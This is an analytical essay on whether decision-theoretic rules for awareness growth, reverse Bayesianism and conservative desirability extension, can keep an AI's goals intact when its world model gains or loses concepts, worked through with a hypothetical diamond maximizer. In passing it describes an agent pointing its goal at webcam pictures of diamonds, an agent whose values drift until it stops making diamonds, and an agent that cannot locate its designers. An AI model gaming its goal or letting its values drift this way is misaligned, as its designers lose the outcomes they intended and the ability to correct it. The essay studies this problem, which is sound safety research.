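# Can awareness-growth rules preserve an AI's values when its concepts change?

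## What goes wrong with a goal when an AI's world model gains concepts?

An ontology shift is a change in the concepts an agent's world model uses to describe the world. Physics went through one in 1911, when Rutherford found that atoms have nuclei. People's goals usually survive such changes with little trouble. Jewellers, for example, still wanted diamonds after Rutherford's discovery. An artificial agent may have more trouble. If its designers wrote its goal in the terms of its old world model, the new model may contain nothing that corresponds to those terms.

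Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have studied several forms of this problem. Stuart Armstrong calls his version model splintering. Decision theorists study a related problem, which is how a rational agent should revise its beliefs and preferences when it comes to consider possibilities it could not consider before. They call this change awareness growth and have proposed rules for the revision. Whether those rules could keep an AI's values intact through an ontology shift depends on the kind of shift and on what "intact" means.

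### The diamond maximizer

The usual illustration is an agent with a very simple goal. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power and a complicated environment. He chose diamond because it seems to have an exact physical definition. *Ontology identification*, a longer treatment of the same thought experiment, measures the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. This goal avoids the problem of defining something as vague as fairness or happiness, but it still has to be connected to the agent's world model.

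The first example is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its observations and rewards. Each hypothesis is an arbitrary program, and the designers understand only its output, a stream of predicted sense data. A good program may well contain a detailed model of atoms, but there is no general rule for finding it, so nobody can write a function that counts the diamonds. If the goal is instead to see pictures of diamonds, the agent will put pictures in front of its own webcam.

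*Ontology identification* therefore describes a more restricted agent, AIXI-atomic, which considers only simulated universes made of classical atoms, roughly the physics of 1900. Each simulation represents a carbon atom as a type-6 token followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. A carbon atom counts as diamond if its list contains exactly four other type-6 tokens, and a utility function can count the atoms that meet this condition.

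Suppose this agent is in our universe, where atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. A person would conclude that a carbon atom was "really" a nucleus with six protons all along, and would carry on making diamonds. *Ontology identification* calls this step utility rebinding and acknowledges that it has no formula for it. AIXI-atomic cannot take this step because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest atomic universe that fits its data contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe around that imaginary computer. It is hard to say what the agent would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make much diamond.

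An agent that gives probability zero to every universe made of quarks behaves exactly like an agent that believes in such universes but is indifferent to everything that happens in them. AIXI-atomic gives probability zero to nuclear physics, so in practice it behaves as if it didn't care about the real world.

*Ontology identification* repeatedly notes that all of this is unrealistic. A bounded agent would not simulate the universe atom by atom. It would use a model with several levels, reasoning about wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. If anything, that makes the problem more pressing. Such an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics, and a change of representation is enough to disconnect the goal from the agent's model.

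### Credence and desirability

Describing precisely what changes in such a case takes a little decision theory. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book about reasoning with unknown possibilities, starts from the propositions that an agent can consider at a given time. These form an algebra, which means that if A and B are in it, so are "not A", "A and B" and "A or B", and that it also contains a proposition bound to be true and one bound to be false. The agent has a credence, or degree of belief, P(A) in each proposition A. Credences run from 0 to 1, the proposition bound to be true gets 1, and if A and B can't both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

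The agent also has preferences. In the theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, each proposition has a desirability, written V, which measures how good the agent would find the news that the proposition is true. Credence and desirability are tied together by one formula. For incompatible A and B,

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose a furnace run will produce a diamond gem, diamond dust or graphite, and the agent's attitudes are these:

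| Result of the run | Credence P | Desirability V |
|---|---|---|
| Gem | 0.1 | 30 |
| Dust | 0.3 | 10 |
| Graphite | 0.6 | 0 |

"The run yields diamond" means "gem or dust". Its desirability is (0.1 × 30 + 0.3 × 10) / 0.4 = 15. This is between 10 and 30, but closer to 10 because dust is more likely than gem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the underlying requirement Averaging: a proposition cannot be better than all the ways it might come true, or worse than all of them.

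Desirability changes with belief. If better news about the furnace raises the agent's probability for gem to 0.3 and lowers its probability for dust to 0.1, the desirability of diamond rises from 15 to 25, even though the agent cares about gems and dust as much as before.

### Savage's consequences and Jeffrey's propositions

Economists more often use the older framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, which consists of states, consequences and acts. States are the features of the world that the agent cannot control, consequences are what it cares about, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. The agent has beliefs about states and desires about consequences. According to *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley 2015), this framework requires that the state determine which consequence follows from each act, that the probability of a state not depend on the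 act, and that a consequence be equally good in whatever state it occurs. To meet the last requirement, Savage asked for consequences specific enough to include everything the agent cares about.

An agent whose concepts may change will struggle to define its utility function over fully specific consequences. In 1900, the most specific consequence a diamond maximizer could describe was some arrangement of atoms. Once it learns of neutrons, it can distinguish several forms of the same arrangement, and the differences might matter. The old consequences were never fully specific, so the utility function no longer has the basis it was assumed to have.

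Jeffrey's theory has no such lowest level of detail. Beliefs and desires attach to the same propositions, and the averaging formula works at every level of detail, so "the run yields diamond" can have a desirability before anyone has thought of dividing it into more specific cases. Bradley uses rain to show how little the old division between states and consequences matters. Rain is a state of the world for a farmer and a consequence for a shaman who does rain dances.

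Jeffrey's agent also doesn't have to rank things it considers impossible. Savage's theory requires preferences over every function from states to consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this includes an act that yields "I drink lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. Jeffrey's theory leaves any proposition with credence zero out of the ranking. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts this as an advantage for agents that are part of the physical world, because they need to represent everything they can entertain, including facts about themselves, but should not have to rank what they take to be impossible.

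Savage's framework can still be useful here. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø developed their influential account of awareness growth in a descendant of it. Jeffrey's theory, meanwhile, does not by itself rebind a goal to new concepts. If a diamond maximizer is certain that nuclei do not exist, it has no preferences about diamonds with nuclei.

### Why ordinary learning does not help

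The standard rule for changing credences is conditionalisation. When an agent learns A for certain, its new credence in any B should equal its old credence in B given A, which is P(A and B) / P(A). If the agent learns that the furnace has not made graphite, its credence in gem rises from 0.1 to 0.25 and its credence in dust from 0.3 to 0.75. The credence it had in graphite moves to the remaining possibilities, and gem stays a third as likely as dust.

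Now suppose the agent realises that carbon can take a form it has never thought of. Its credences in gem, dust and graphite already add up to 1, so none is left for a fourth possibility. Conditionalisation can only move credence among propositions in the algebra, and the new one was not in it, even with credence zero. If the new possibility is to get 0.1, the old ones must lose 0.1 in total, and conditionalisation does not determine how much each should lose. The best-known proposal for dividing this loss is reverse Bayesianism, the rule that awareness growth leaves the ratios between old credences unchanged.

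Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can, in general, prepare for new concepts by reserving some credence for "something else", since it would have to grasp the whole space of possibilities to know what "something else" covers.

Awareness can grow by expansion or by refinement. Suppose a tenant is wondering whether her rent will go up. If it occurs to her that the landlord might sell, in which case there will be no rent to pay, that is an expansion, because a sale is incompatible with every possibility she had in mind. If it occurs to her instead that interest rates might change, that is a refinement, because each of her old possibilities divides into finer ones. Real cases can mix the two.

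Whether an agent's awareness has grown by refinement or by expansion depends on how the agent saw things before. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a conservationist who wants to release a moth to eat an invasive cactus, and later realises that the moth might become a pest itself. Her awareness grows by refinement if she had never raised the question, and by expansion if she had tacitly assumed the moth was harmless, though the facts about the moth are the same in both cases. An AI's designers would face the same ambiguity when they tried to work out what their system's old concepts had taken for granted.

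### Three test cases

Three versions of the diamond story keep the difficulties apart.

(a) The agent learns about isotopes, and "diamond" divides into carbon-12 diamond and carbon-13 diamond. Real crystals contain both, with about one carbon-13 atom in a hundred, but we can safely treat each crystal as all one or all the other. This is a refinement. Every old proposition survives, and the credences of the two new kinds add up to whatever credence diamond has. The agent has to decide how much it cares about each kind.

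*Ontology identification* raises the question of whether carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon for someone who cares about diamonds. It compares this case to chimpanzees. People who are used to caring about whole human minds learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of these parts, such as empathy, but lack others, such as recursive language. Someone who knew all the facts about brains would still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. If that is right, even a plain refinement can require a value judgement that the old goal did not contain.

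(b) The agent knows two forms of solid carbon, diamond and graphite, and then conceives of fullerenes, molecules in which carbon atoms form a closed cage. This is an expansion only if the agent is cruder than AIXI-atomic. An agent that thinks in atoms could have described a fullerene from the start, and would have scored it at zero because each atom in the cage bonds to three others instead of four. So this agent must treat the forms of carbon as basic categories and assume that there are only two. Its existing attitudes constrain it less than in case (a), where the desirabilities of carbon-12 and carbon-13 diamond must average out to the desirability of diamond. Its attitudes to diamond and graphite don't limit how desirable it may find a fullerene.

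(c) The agent replaces a theory of atoms with a theory of fields, in which atoms are not basic. This change doesn't just add concepts. It also removes "carbon atom", the concept in which the agent's goal was written, from the basic vocabulary. If anything in the new theory corresponds to "carbon atom", it is a complicated pattern in the fields that someone has to identify. This is reinterpretation, a change in what an old concept refers to or the loss of the concept. *Ontology identification* compares this to a person who hears that reality is only atoms and the void, and wonders what room that leaves for love.

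The first two cases come with an obvious embedding, a map from each old proposition to its new counterpart. For example, "the run yields diamond" maps to "the run yields diamond". In the third case, someone must supply the map or find a way to compute it. Peter de Blanc attempted to find a way to compute it in a paper on what he called ontological crises. Steele and Stefánsson's model does not cover the third case, because it adds new basic propositions as awareness grows but never removes old ones. They acknowledge that giving up a concept can be a rational response to what one has learned, as when a believer in homeopathy finds that it has no physical effect and stops counting it as a treatment, but they leave such cases for later work.

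### What would it mean to preserve values?

The most literal answer is that old propositions keep their old desirabilities. If V(diamond) was 15 before the agent heard of isotopes, it is 15 afterwards. But ordinary learning about furnaces can change the desirability of diamond from 15 to 25, so the requirement should be only that new concepts alone don't change it.

Even then, the old value constrains the new ones very little. Suppose the agent thinks that 99 per cent of diamonds are carbon-12 and 1 per cent are carbon-13. It could value both kinds at 15, or it could value carbon-12 diamond at 0 and carbon-13 diamond at 1,500, since 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,500 = 15. Both assignments preserve the old desirability of diamond exactly, but an agent with the first would go on making diamonds, while an agent with the second would throw away 99 in every 100.

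A weaker standard requires only that, in any situation the agent could have described before it gained the new concepts, it choose as it would have chosen then. Doubling every desirability would violate the first standard but not this one. The weaker standard is also easier to check from outside. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, preferences that satisfy Jeffrey's conditions do not in general determine a single pair of credences and desirabilities, so someone who could see only the agent's choices might be unable to tell whether those numbers had changed. But the standard doesn't settle what counts as the same situation. The agent that prizes carbon-13 will choose as before if it knows only that a furnace makes diamond. If it learns which isotope the furnace uses, it may choose differently, and the standard is of little use until someone decides whether that is still the old situation.

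Designers presumably have a different standard, which is that they would endorse the agent's choices in new situations. AIXI-atomic meets the first standard but fails this one. Its utility function never changes and it counts type-6 tokens to the end, but it is useless for making diamonds. An agent could also meet the designers' standard while failing the first. Designers who learned that some diamonds contain dangerous amounts of radioactive carbon-14 might well want their agent to value diamond a little less than before.

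This last standard is the one that matters for safety, and it is the hardest to turn into a rule, because the designers may have no view about isotopes until somebody asks them. The agent could ask, but *Ontology identification* notes that it must then be able to find its designers in the new world model. If its instructions describe them as things made of carbon atoms, and the new model contains only quantum fields, the agent can't identify them any more than it can identify diamonds.

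## What does reverse Bayesianism keep fixed?

Karni and Vierø's theory of awareness growth starts from something close to the weaker standard, on which an agent that gains a concept should choose as before in any situation it could already describe. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2013), they turned this idea into a condition on preferences and proved that the ratios between the agent's old credences stay the same. The utilities of the old outcomes also stay the same, but that part of the result is much less of a discovery than it looks.

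### Building states from acts and consequences

Most decision theories take a list of possible states of the world as given. Karni and Vierø construct the list from what the agent thinks it can do and what it thinks might result. Suppose a diamond maximizer can press carbon or bake it, and knows of two possible results, diamond and graphite. A state specifies one result for each act, so there are four states.

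| Act | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | diamond | diamond | graphite | graphite |
| Bake | diamond | graphite | diamond | graphite |

These are the conceivable states, but the agent can give some of them credence zero. If it is sure that baking never makes diamond, it gives s1 and s3 credence zero. Karni and Vierø call such states null and define them through the agent's choices. A state is null if the agent doesn't care what it would receive in that state. All other conceivable states are feasible.

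The agent can also consider bets on the states, such as one that pays a diamond in s2 and graphite otherwise. The prizes may be lotteries. Nobody has to offer these bets, but the agent's preferences among them reveal its credences and utilities.

Once the agent conceives of fullerenes, each act has three possible results, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 states. The four old states remain, and in each of the five new ones at least one act produces a fullerene. Karni and Vierø's example of discovering a consequence is Columbus, who could plan for shipwreck or for reaching India, but not for reaching a continent he had never heard of.

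Discovering an act, by contrast, divides the old states without adding any outside them. If the agent thinks of setting off an explosion next to the carbon, the four old states become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, because each divides in two according to whether the explosion would give diamond or graphite. The invention of option trading was a discovery of this sort, because it gave people new ways to make and lose money but the gains and losses themselves were familiar.

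An agent that already knows of an act and a consequence can also discover a link between them. Evidence that baking can make diamond adds no conceivable states, but s1 and s3 stop being null. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but did not see that the bowls led to the disease.

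### From preferences to the ratio rule

Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximises expected utility at every stage. It multiplies the utility of each result by its credence in the state that leads to it, adds up the products, and prefers the act with the highest total. Further axioms connect its preferences before a discovery with those after it. When the discovery is a new consequence, the main axiom is awareness consistency. If two acts give the same result as each other in every new state, the agent must rank them as it ranked their old versions, which covered only the old states.

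A horse race shows how this leads to the ratio rule. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, imagines someone who thinks a race has only two runners, Speedy and Steady, and has carefully worked out their chances. At the last minute she hears of a third horse, about which she knows nothing. Suppose that before hearing of it, her credences were 0.6 for Speedy and 0.4 for Steady. She would then have been indifferent between a ticket that pays £100 if Speedy wins and one that gives her a 60 per cent chance of £100 whichever horse wins.

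If both tickets instead pay nothing when the third horse wins, they are alike in the new case, so awareness consistency requires her to remain indifferent between them. The Speedy ticket pays with probability P⁺(Speedy), and the lottery ticket pays with probability 0.6 × [P⁺(Speedy) + P⁺(Steady)]. These probabilities are equal only if Speedy has 60 per cent of the credence left for the two old horses. If the third horse receives 0.2, Speedy gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and Steady gets 0.32.

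The same reasoning works for any number of states. For any old events A and B that were not null,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

If she later learns that the third horse has dropped out, conditionalisation returns her to her original probabilities of 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 for Speedy and 0.4 for Steady, which is why the rule is called "reverse Bayesianism". Karni and Vierø use parallel axioms to derive the same rule for new acts and new links.

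The rule does not determine how much credence the newcomer receives. All of these satisfy it:

| Third horse | Speedy | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.594 | 0.396 |
| 0.20 | 0.480 | 0.320 |
| 0.90 | 0.060 | 0.040 |

Karni and Vierø acknowledge that reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine the probability of a newly discovered possibility. They don't regard this as a serious limitation, because ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's first credences either. In both cases the numbers come from the agent's own preferences, and once we know the new possibility's probability, all the others follow. This seems right, but an agent whose concepts keep growing needs a new number at every discovery, whereas an ordinary Bayesian needs a starting point only once. The theory also allows the agent to assign a probability of 0.9 to anything it has just thought of.

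### Why keep the old ratios?

Someone who doubts the ratio rule might also doubt awareness consistency, which is roughly the same idea expressed in bets. Bradley has a more direct argument from three principles. The agent's new set of possibilities should include a win for the third horse. Her new credences should be consistent. And if what she learns gives her no reason to revise some part of her beliefs, she shouldn't revise it.

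Almost any set of numbers could satisfy the first two principles, so most of the constraint comes from the last, which Bradley calls Conservatism. He combines it with the premise that merely learning of a new possibility does not change the balance of reasons for and against the old ones. Her research favoured Speedy over Steady by three to two. The existence of another horse she knows nothing about is no evidence that the research was wrong, so she should still favour Speedy by three to two.

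The argument's premise is open to attack. Bradley allows that if the horses' performance depends on how many are running, news of a third runner is evidence about the other two. He would treat this as a growth in awareness combined with new information. He also accepts that a new possibility may prompt further enquiry, which may change the old ratios, but he would model that as a later step. Conservatism then applies only to the pure growth in awareness. Critics of the rule dispute whether an agent can always separate this growth from learning, and they have built counterexamples around this point.

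Economists who apply the rule face the same difficulty. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, study a buyer who has not thought of some of the costs a contractor might face. The contractor can tell her about them before she offers him a contract. If he does, she will ask why he told her, and the answer may let her rule out some of the costs she already had in mind. Francetich and Schipper therefore have her keep the old ratios only among the costs she cannot rule out. An AI system that hears of new possibilities from people or other AI systems would often be in her position.

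### What the theory assumes about values

In this framework, lotteries measure how much the agent values each consequence. The agent in the furnace example has a utility of 30 for a gem, 10 for dust and 0 for graphite, so it is indifferent between dust for certain and a lottery with a one-third chance of a gem and a two-thirds chance of graphite. Karni and Vierø's axiom of invariant risk preferences requires the agent to rank all lotteries over known consequences the same way after a discovery as before it. So when the agent learns of fullerenes, dust must still be a third of the way from graphite to a gem in utility. With a suitable choice of scale, all three keep their old utilities.

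Karni and Vierø assume as an axiom that agents' values stay stable when their concepts grow, so this theorem does not prove that rational agents keep their values.

Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018), in *Belief consistency and invariant risk preferences*, later proved that the axiom is unnecessary because it follows from awareness consistency and the axioms of expected utility. Suppose two bets both yield graphite in every new state, but in every old state one yields dust and the other yields the gem-or-graphite lottery. Awareness consistency requires the agent to rank these bets as it did before. Since they differ only in whether they yield dust or the lottery, the agent must also rank dust and the lottery as it did before.

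Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) accepted the result and dropped the axiom in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a generalisation of the theory. They also weakened awareness consistency so that a discovery can rule out old states. When it does, the ratio rule applies only to the remaining states.

Value stability can be derived only from a premise that already contains it. Preferences combine beliefs with values, so requiring old preferences to persist partly means requiring old values to persist. For example, an agent that suddenly started to like dust when it heard of fullerenes would violate awareness consistency.

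A weaker version of the theory separates the two kinds of stability. In *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) no longer assume that the agent maximises expected utility. They replace awareness consistency with an axiom that covers only bets whose prizes are the best and worst known consequences. This is enough to preserve the ratios between old credences. But an agent could satisfy the axiom and keep those ratios while changing how much it values dust, which is neither the best nor the worst consequence. Karni and Vierø assume invariant risk preferences separately in this paper.

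The assumption makes sense given what economists want from the theory. In the same paper, Karni and Vierø quote Kelvin Lancaster, who complained in 1966 that complete knowledge of a consumer's preferences among existing goods was no help in predicting her preferences once a new good appeared. An economist can reasonably assume that the consumer's tastes in the old goods will persist and see what follows. An AI designer cannot assume that a system's values will persist, because the designer has to make them persist. If learning a new concept alters the system's utilities, the system has violated the axioms, but nothing in the theory prevents this.

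The theory might still help a designer test whether a system's values have changed. Unlike Jeffrey's theory, it derives unique credences from the agent's choices, and utilities that are unique up to a choice of scale. A designer could ask the system to rank lotteries over gems, dust and graphite before and after it learned about fullerenes. If the two rankings differed, the system's values would have changed.

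A system could pass this test and still behave very differently. Chambers and Hayashi's comment on the theory, *Reverse Bayesianism* (2018), showed that when an agent discovers new consequences, its preferences among the acts it can perform may reverse in arbitrary ways, even if an observer knows exactly how the agent ranks the consequences.

Suppose the agent that can press or bake carbon gives diamond a utility of 10 and graphite 0, and gives credence 0.5 each to s2 and s4. Pressing has an expected utility of 5 and baking has 0. The agent then conceives of fullerenes and gives them a utility of 6. It gives credence 0.5 to a new state in which pressing yields graphite and baking yields a fullerene, which leaves 0.25 each for s2 and s4. Pressing now has an expected utility of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and baking has 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the agent bakes, even though all its old utilities and credence ratios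 are unchanged.

The agent may be right to switch to baking if baking really does have a good chance of making fullerenes and the agent's designers would also value them at 6. But designers who had only seen the agent press carbon could not have relied on the theory to predict that it would keep doing so.

### Isotopes

In case (a), "diamond" splits into carbon-12 diamond and carbon-13 diamond. If the agent's credences were 0.4 in diamond and 0.6 in graphite, their ratio must stay at two to three. The split adds no possibility outside diamond and graphite, so the two credences still sum to 1 and diamond keeps exactly 0.4.

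Hayashi (2012), in *Expanding state space and extension of beliefs*, reached this result by assuming that the agent should not change its ranking of acts to which the discovery is irrelevant, a condition much like awareness consistency. Given some other standard axioms, the agent's new credences must then agree with its old ones wherever the old ones apply. Some models of belief lack this property. Karni and Vierø mention one by David Ahn and Haluk Ergin, in which the parts of an event can have a higher total probability than the event had before anyone divided it.

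The ratio rule doesn't determine how the 0.4 divides between the isotopes. The agent could give 0.396 to carbon-12 diamond and 0.004 to carbon-13 diamond, or 0.2 to each. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) extends the rule to discoveries that come with evidence, and its example shows that the choice of split can later affect the old propositions.

A patient has credence 1/2 in disease A and 1/4 in each of B and C. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The ratio of his credence in A to his credence in B should remain two to one. But his new credence in A depends on how he divides his credence in C between the variants. If he splits it equally, his credence in A becomes 4/7. If he thinks almost every case of C is C2, it becomes nearly 2/3.

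The theory gives even less guidance about the agent's values in this case. It assigns utilities to consequences, so somebody has to decide whether the isotopes are part of the consequences. If "diamond" remains a single consequence and the isotopes only distinguish between states, the agent must value both kinds equally, because its utility function cannot distinguish them.

If the designers replace "diamond" with two consequences, graphite is the only consequence on both the old list and the new one. Invariant risk preferences applies only to lotteries over consequences on both lists, and with graphite alone there are no two lotteries to compare. The agent could therefore come to dislike both kinds of diamond. Even Jeffrey's averaging requirement would not prevent this, because "diamond" is no longer on the list and has no value for the values of the two kinds to average to.

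### Fullerenes

Case (b) is much closer to what Karni and Vierø had in mind. If the furnace agent gives fullerenes a credence of 0.1, its credences in gem, dust and graphite each fall by 10%, from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.09, 0.27 and 0.54. Its credence in "the run yields diamond" falls from 0.4 to 0.36, but the desirability of that proposition is still 15, because gems and dust have the same utilities as before and dust is still three times as likely as a gem.

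These figures assume that the agent's old concept of graphite matches its new one. Suppose instead that a program applied the label "graphite" to anything that failed a test for diamond. The old "graphite" would then have already included fullerenes. Diamond should keep its 0.4, and the new, narrower "graphite" should share the old 0.6 with fullerenes. Following a proposal by the philosopher Joe Roussos, Bradley accepts that one has to choose an embedding before applying the ratio rule. He also accepts that reverse Bayesianism needs a better account of how to choose one. In an AI system, choosing an embedding would mean finding out what the program's old label covered.

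Even with the right embedding, the axioms allow the agent to give fullerenes a utility of 1,000. It would still prefer gems to dust and dust to graphite, by the same margins as before. But it would now give up a guaranteed gem, with a utility of 30, for a 4 per cent chance of a fullerene, which has an expected utility of 40. It would therefore stop trying to make diamonds.

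## Can desirabilities be extended conservatively to new propositions?

Karni and Vierø attach utilities to a list of consequences, so when two isotopes replace "diamond" on the list, the utility of diamond disappears with it. In Jeffrey's theory, "the run yields diamond" remains a proposition with a desirability after the agent has learned to divide it, so a conservative rule can preserve that desirability. Bradley, who defended the ratio rule with the example of the horse race, thinks that an agent whose awareness grows should carry over its desires as well as its beliefs. The resulting rule preserves the agent's preferences among old propositions, but it hardly constrains how much the agent cares about a new distinction.

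### Desirability given a condition

*A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley, 2006) gives the tautology, which is always true, a desirability of 0. The agent is already certain of it, so it is neither good news nor bad. In the furnace example, graphite had a desirability of 0, and the run as a whole had a desirability of 0.1 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 6. Subtracting 6 from every desirability sets the tautology to 0 instead. The differences between results stay the same, but each desirability now measures how much better or worse a result is than the agent expected.

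Bradley then defines the desirability of B given A. On this scale it is

V(B|A) = V(AB) − V(A),

where AB means "A and B". Conditional probability divides by P(A), which takes out how likely A is. Conditional desirability subtracts V(A), which takes out how good A is.

| Result | Credence | V, graphite at 0 | V, tautology at 0 | V given diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gem | 0.1 | 30 | 24 | 15 |
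| Dust | 0.3 | 10 | 4 | −5 |
| Diamond (gem or dust) | 0.4 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Graphite | 0.6 | 0 | −6 | – |

Once the agent takes diamond for granted, diamond is no longer news and has a value of 0. A gem is then 15 better than expected and dust is 5 worse. In Bradley's example, the desirability of getting wet, given rain, is the difference that getting wet makes when it rains, excluding how good or bad the rain itself is.

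### The rule

Mahtani (2020) criticises Bradley's account in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* and quotes his principles for the two kinds of awareness growth. In a refinement, Bradley holds, learning that an old proposition can be divided is not in itself a reason to revise one's attitude to it. In an expansion, the agent should "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences", meaning the attitudes that compare one old proposition with another.

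Neither principle is a formula for desirabilities. The following is a reconstruction, which combines them with Bradley's definition of conditional desirability. Let D, the old domain, be the proposition that one of the old possibilities is true. Then for every old proposition A,

P⁺(A|D) = P(A) and V⁺(A|D) = V(A).

Reverse Bayesianism is the equation for credences, and conservative desirability extension is the equation for desirabilities. Both presuppose an embedding. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) treats choosing the embedding as a separate, earlier stage.

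The formula is slightly stronger than Bradley's words, because an agent could keep all its preferences while doubling every desirability. The gap is small, however. Bradley's 2006 paper adds conditional prospects, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip will be cancelled", to Jeffrey's theory. He proves that preferences over this larger set, if they satisfy his axioms, determine the agent's credences and, apart from the choice of zero and unit, its desirabilities. So if an agent kept all these preferences, its desirabilities could differ from the formula only in their unit of measurement.

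### Fullerenes

Suppose the furnace agent hears of fullerenes, gives them a credence of 0.2 and finds them rather bad, with a desirability of −8. The tautology must still have desirability 0, so

0.8 × V⁺(D) + 0.2 × (−8) = 0,

and V⁺(D) = 2. The agent used to be certain that the run would yield one of the familiar results. Now that something worse might happen, a familiar result is mildly good news. Every old result rises by the same 2 points.

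| Result | New credence | V⁺ | V⁺ given the old domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gem | 0.08 | 26 | 24 |
| Dust | 0.24 | 6 | 4 |
| Diamond | 0.32 | 11 | 9 |
| Graphite | 0.48 | −4 | −6 |
| Old domain | 0.80 | 2 | 0 |
| Fullerene | 0.20 | −8 | – |

A gem is still 20 points better than dust and 30 better than graphite, so the agent will make the same choices as before among the old results and gambles on them. But every raw figure has changed, so a designer comparing them would have to subtract V⁺(D) before drawing any conclusion about the agent's values.

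The condition "given the old domain" matters even more for propositions that cover the new possibility. "The run doesn't yield graphite" used to be equivalent to "the run yields diamond" and had a desirability of 9. It now covers fullerenes too, so its desirability is (0.32 × 11 + 0.2 × (−8)) / 0.52, or about 3.7. Given the old domain, its desirability is still 11 − 2 = 9.

The agent can take any attitude to the fullerenes themselves. A new proposition with a credence of 0.01 and a desirability of −198 would also raise the old domain's desirability to 2. As in Karni and Vierø's theory, the agent could even value fullerenes so highly that it stopped pursuing diamonds.

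### Joyce's alternative measure

The decision theorist James Joyce rejects Bradley's definition of conditional desirability. As Bradley explains in his replies to critics, Joyce prefers an absolute measure, on which the desirability of B supposing A is the desirability of A and B together. Joyce thinks people need such a measure to compare how things would stand if they chose different acts. Bradley accepts that both measures are of interest, but finds it odd to combine an absolute measure of desire with ordinary conditional probability, which is relative.

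On Joyce's measure, the same conservative rule would require every old proposition to keep its old desirability. A gem would stay at 24 and the old domain at 0. If the tautology also had to stay at 0, averaging would force the desirability of fullerenes to 0, and an agent could never become aware of a possibility that was better or worse than it had expected. To avoid this, the rule must let the tautology's desirability change. In the example, fullerenes are 10 points worse than the old domain, so they would be at −10 and the tautology at −2. All the differences in desirability are then the same as in the table, and so are the agent's choices. In a refinement the old domain is the tautology, so the two versions of the rule coincide, and the difficulty with isotopes remains whichever view of conditional desire is right.

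### Isotopes

Take a simpler furnace, which is as likely to make diamond as graphite, and an agent that puts diamond at 10 and graphite at −10. The agent learns about isotopes and thinks that any diamond is equally likely to be carbon-12 or carbon-13. (The isotopes in graphite can be left aside.) Since this adds nothing outside the old domain, the rule requires diamond to stay at 10. By averaging,

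0.5 × V⁺(carbon-12 diamond) + 0.5 × V⁺(carbon-13 diamond) = 10.

Any two numbers that add up to 20 satisfy this.

| Carbon-12 diamond | Carbon-13 diamond | V⁺(carbon-12 given diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | −80 | 90 |

Agents with these three sets of values all obey conservative desirability extension, and they will behave identically as long as they know only that a furnace makes diamond. But suppose a new setting ensures that any diamond is carbon-12. A diamond made with that setting is worth 10, 20 or 100, depending on the agent. If using the setting means giving up something else worth 50 points, only the agent with the values (100, −80) will use it. If the only carbon in the workshop is carbon-13, that agent will make graphite, at −10, rather than diamond, at −80.

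The last column of the table measures how much the isotope matters to the agent once it has a diamond. An agent that has never heard of isotopes has no such attitude for the rule to preserve.

The values of rare kinds are the least constrained. If one diamond in a hundred is carbon-13, the agent can raise the value of carbon-13 diamonds by 99 points and compensate by lowering the value of carbon-12 diamonds by one point. Observers who saw only typical diamonds would have trouble noticing the change.

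The number of free choices also grows quickly. If an agent learns ten yes-or-no distinctions that cut across one another, "diamond" divides into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds. The rule gives one equation for their desirabilities, so 1,023 of them remain free. The ratio rule leaves the same number of credences free.

Bradley might not regard this as a defect. *Changing Your Mind*, a chapter of *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley 2017), distinguishes several ways in which an agent's attitudes can change, including extending them to a larger domain and forming an opinion where it had none. On this view, conservative extension carries the old attitudes across, and the agent forms an opinion about isotopes in a separate step. That seems reasonable for a person, who can think about isotopes and come to a view, but someone building a diamond maximizer needs to know what view it will come to.

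### Indifference to new distinctions

The simplest supplement makes the agent indifferent to every new distinction, so both kinds of diamond are worth 10. Most people would want this answer for carbon-12 and carbon-13, but the supplement assumes that the old concepts already captured everything that mattered.

For an agent with few concepts, that assumption is dangerous. Suppose the furnace agent thinks only about diamond and graphite, then comes to understand that some runs fill the workshop with carbon monoxide. Under indifference, it would have to value a diamond from a run that poisons the workers as highly as any other diamond. Its old goal did not mention the workers, but its designers presumably took the workers' safety for granted.

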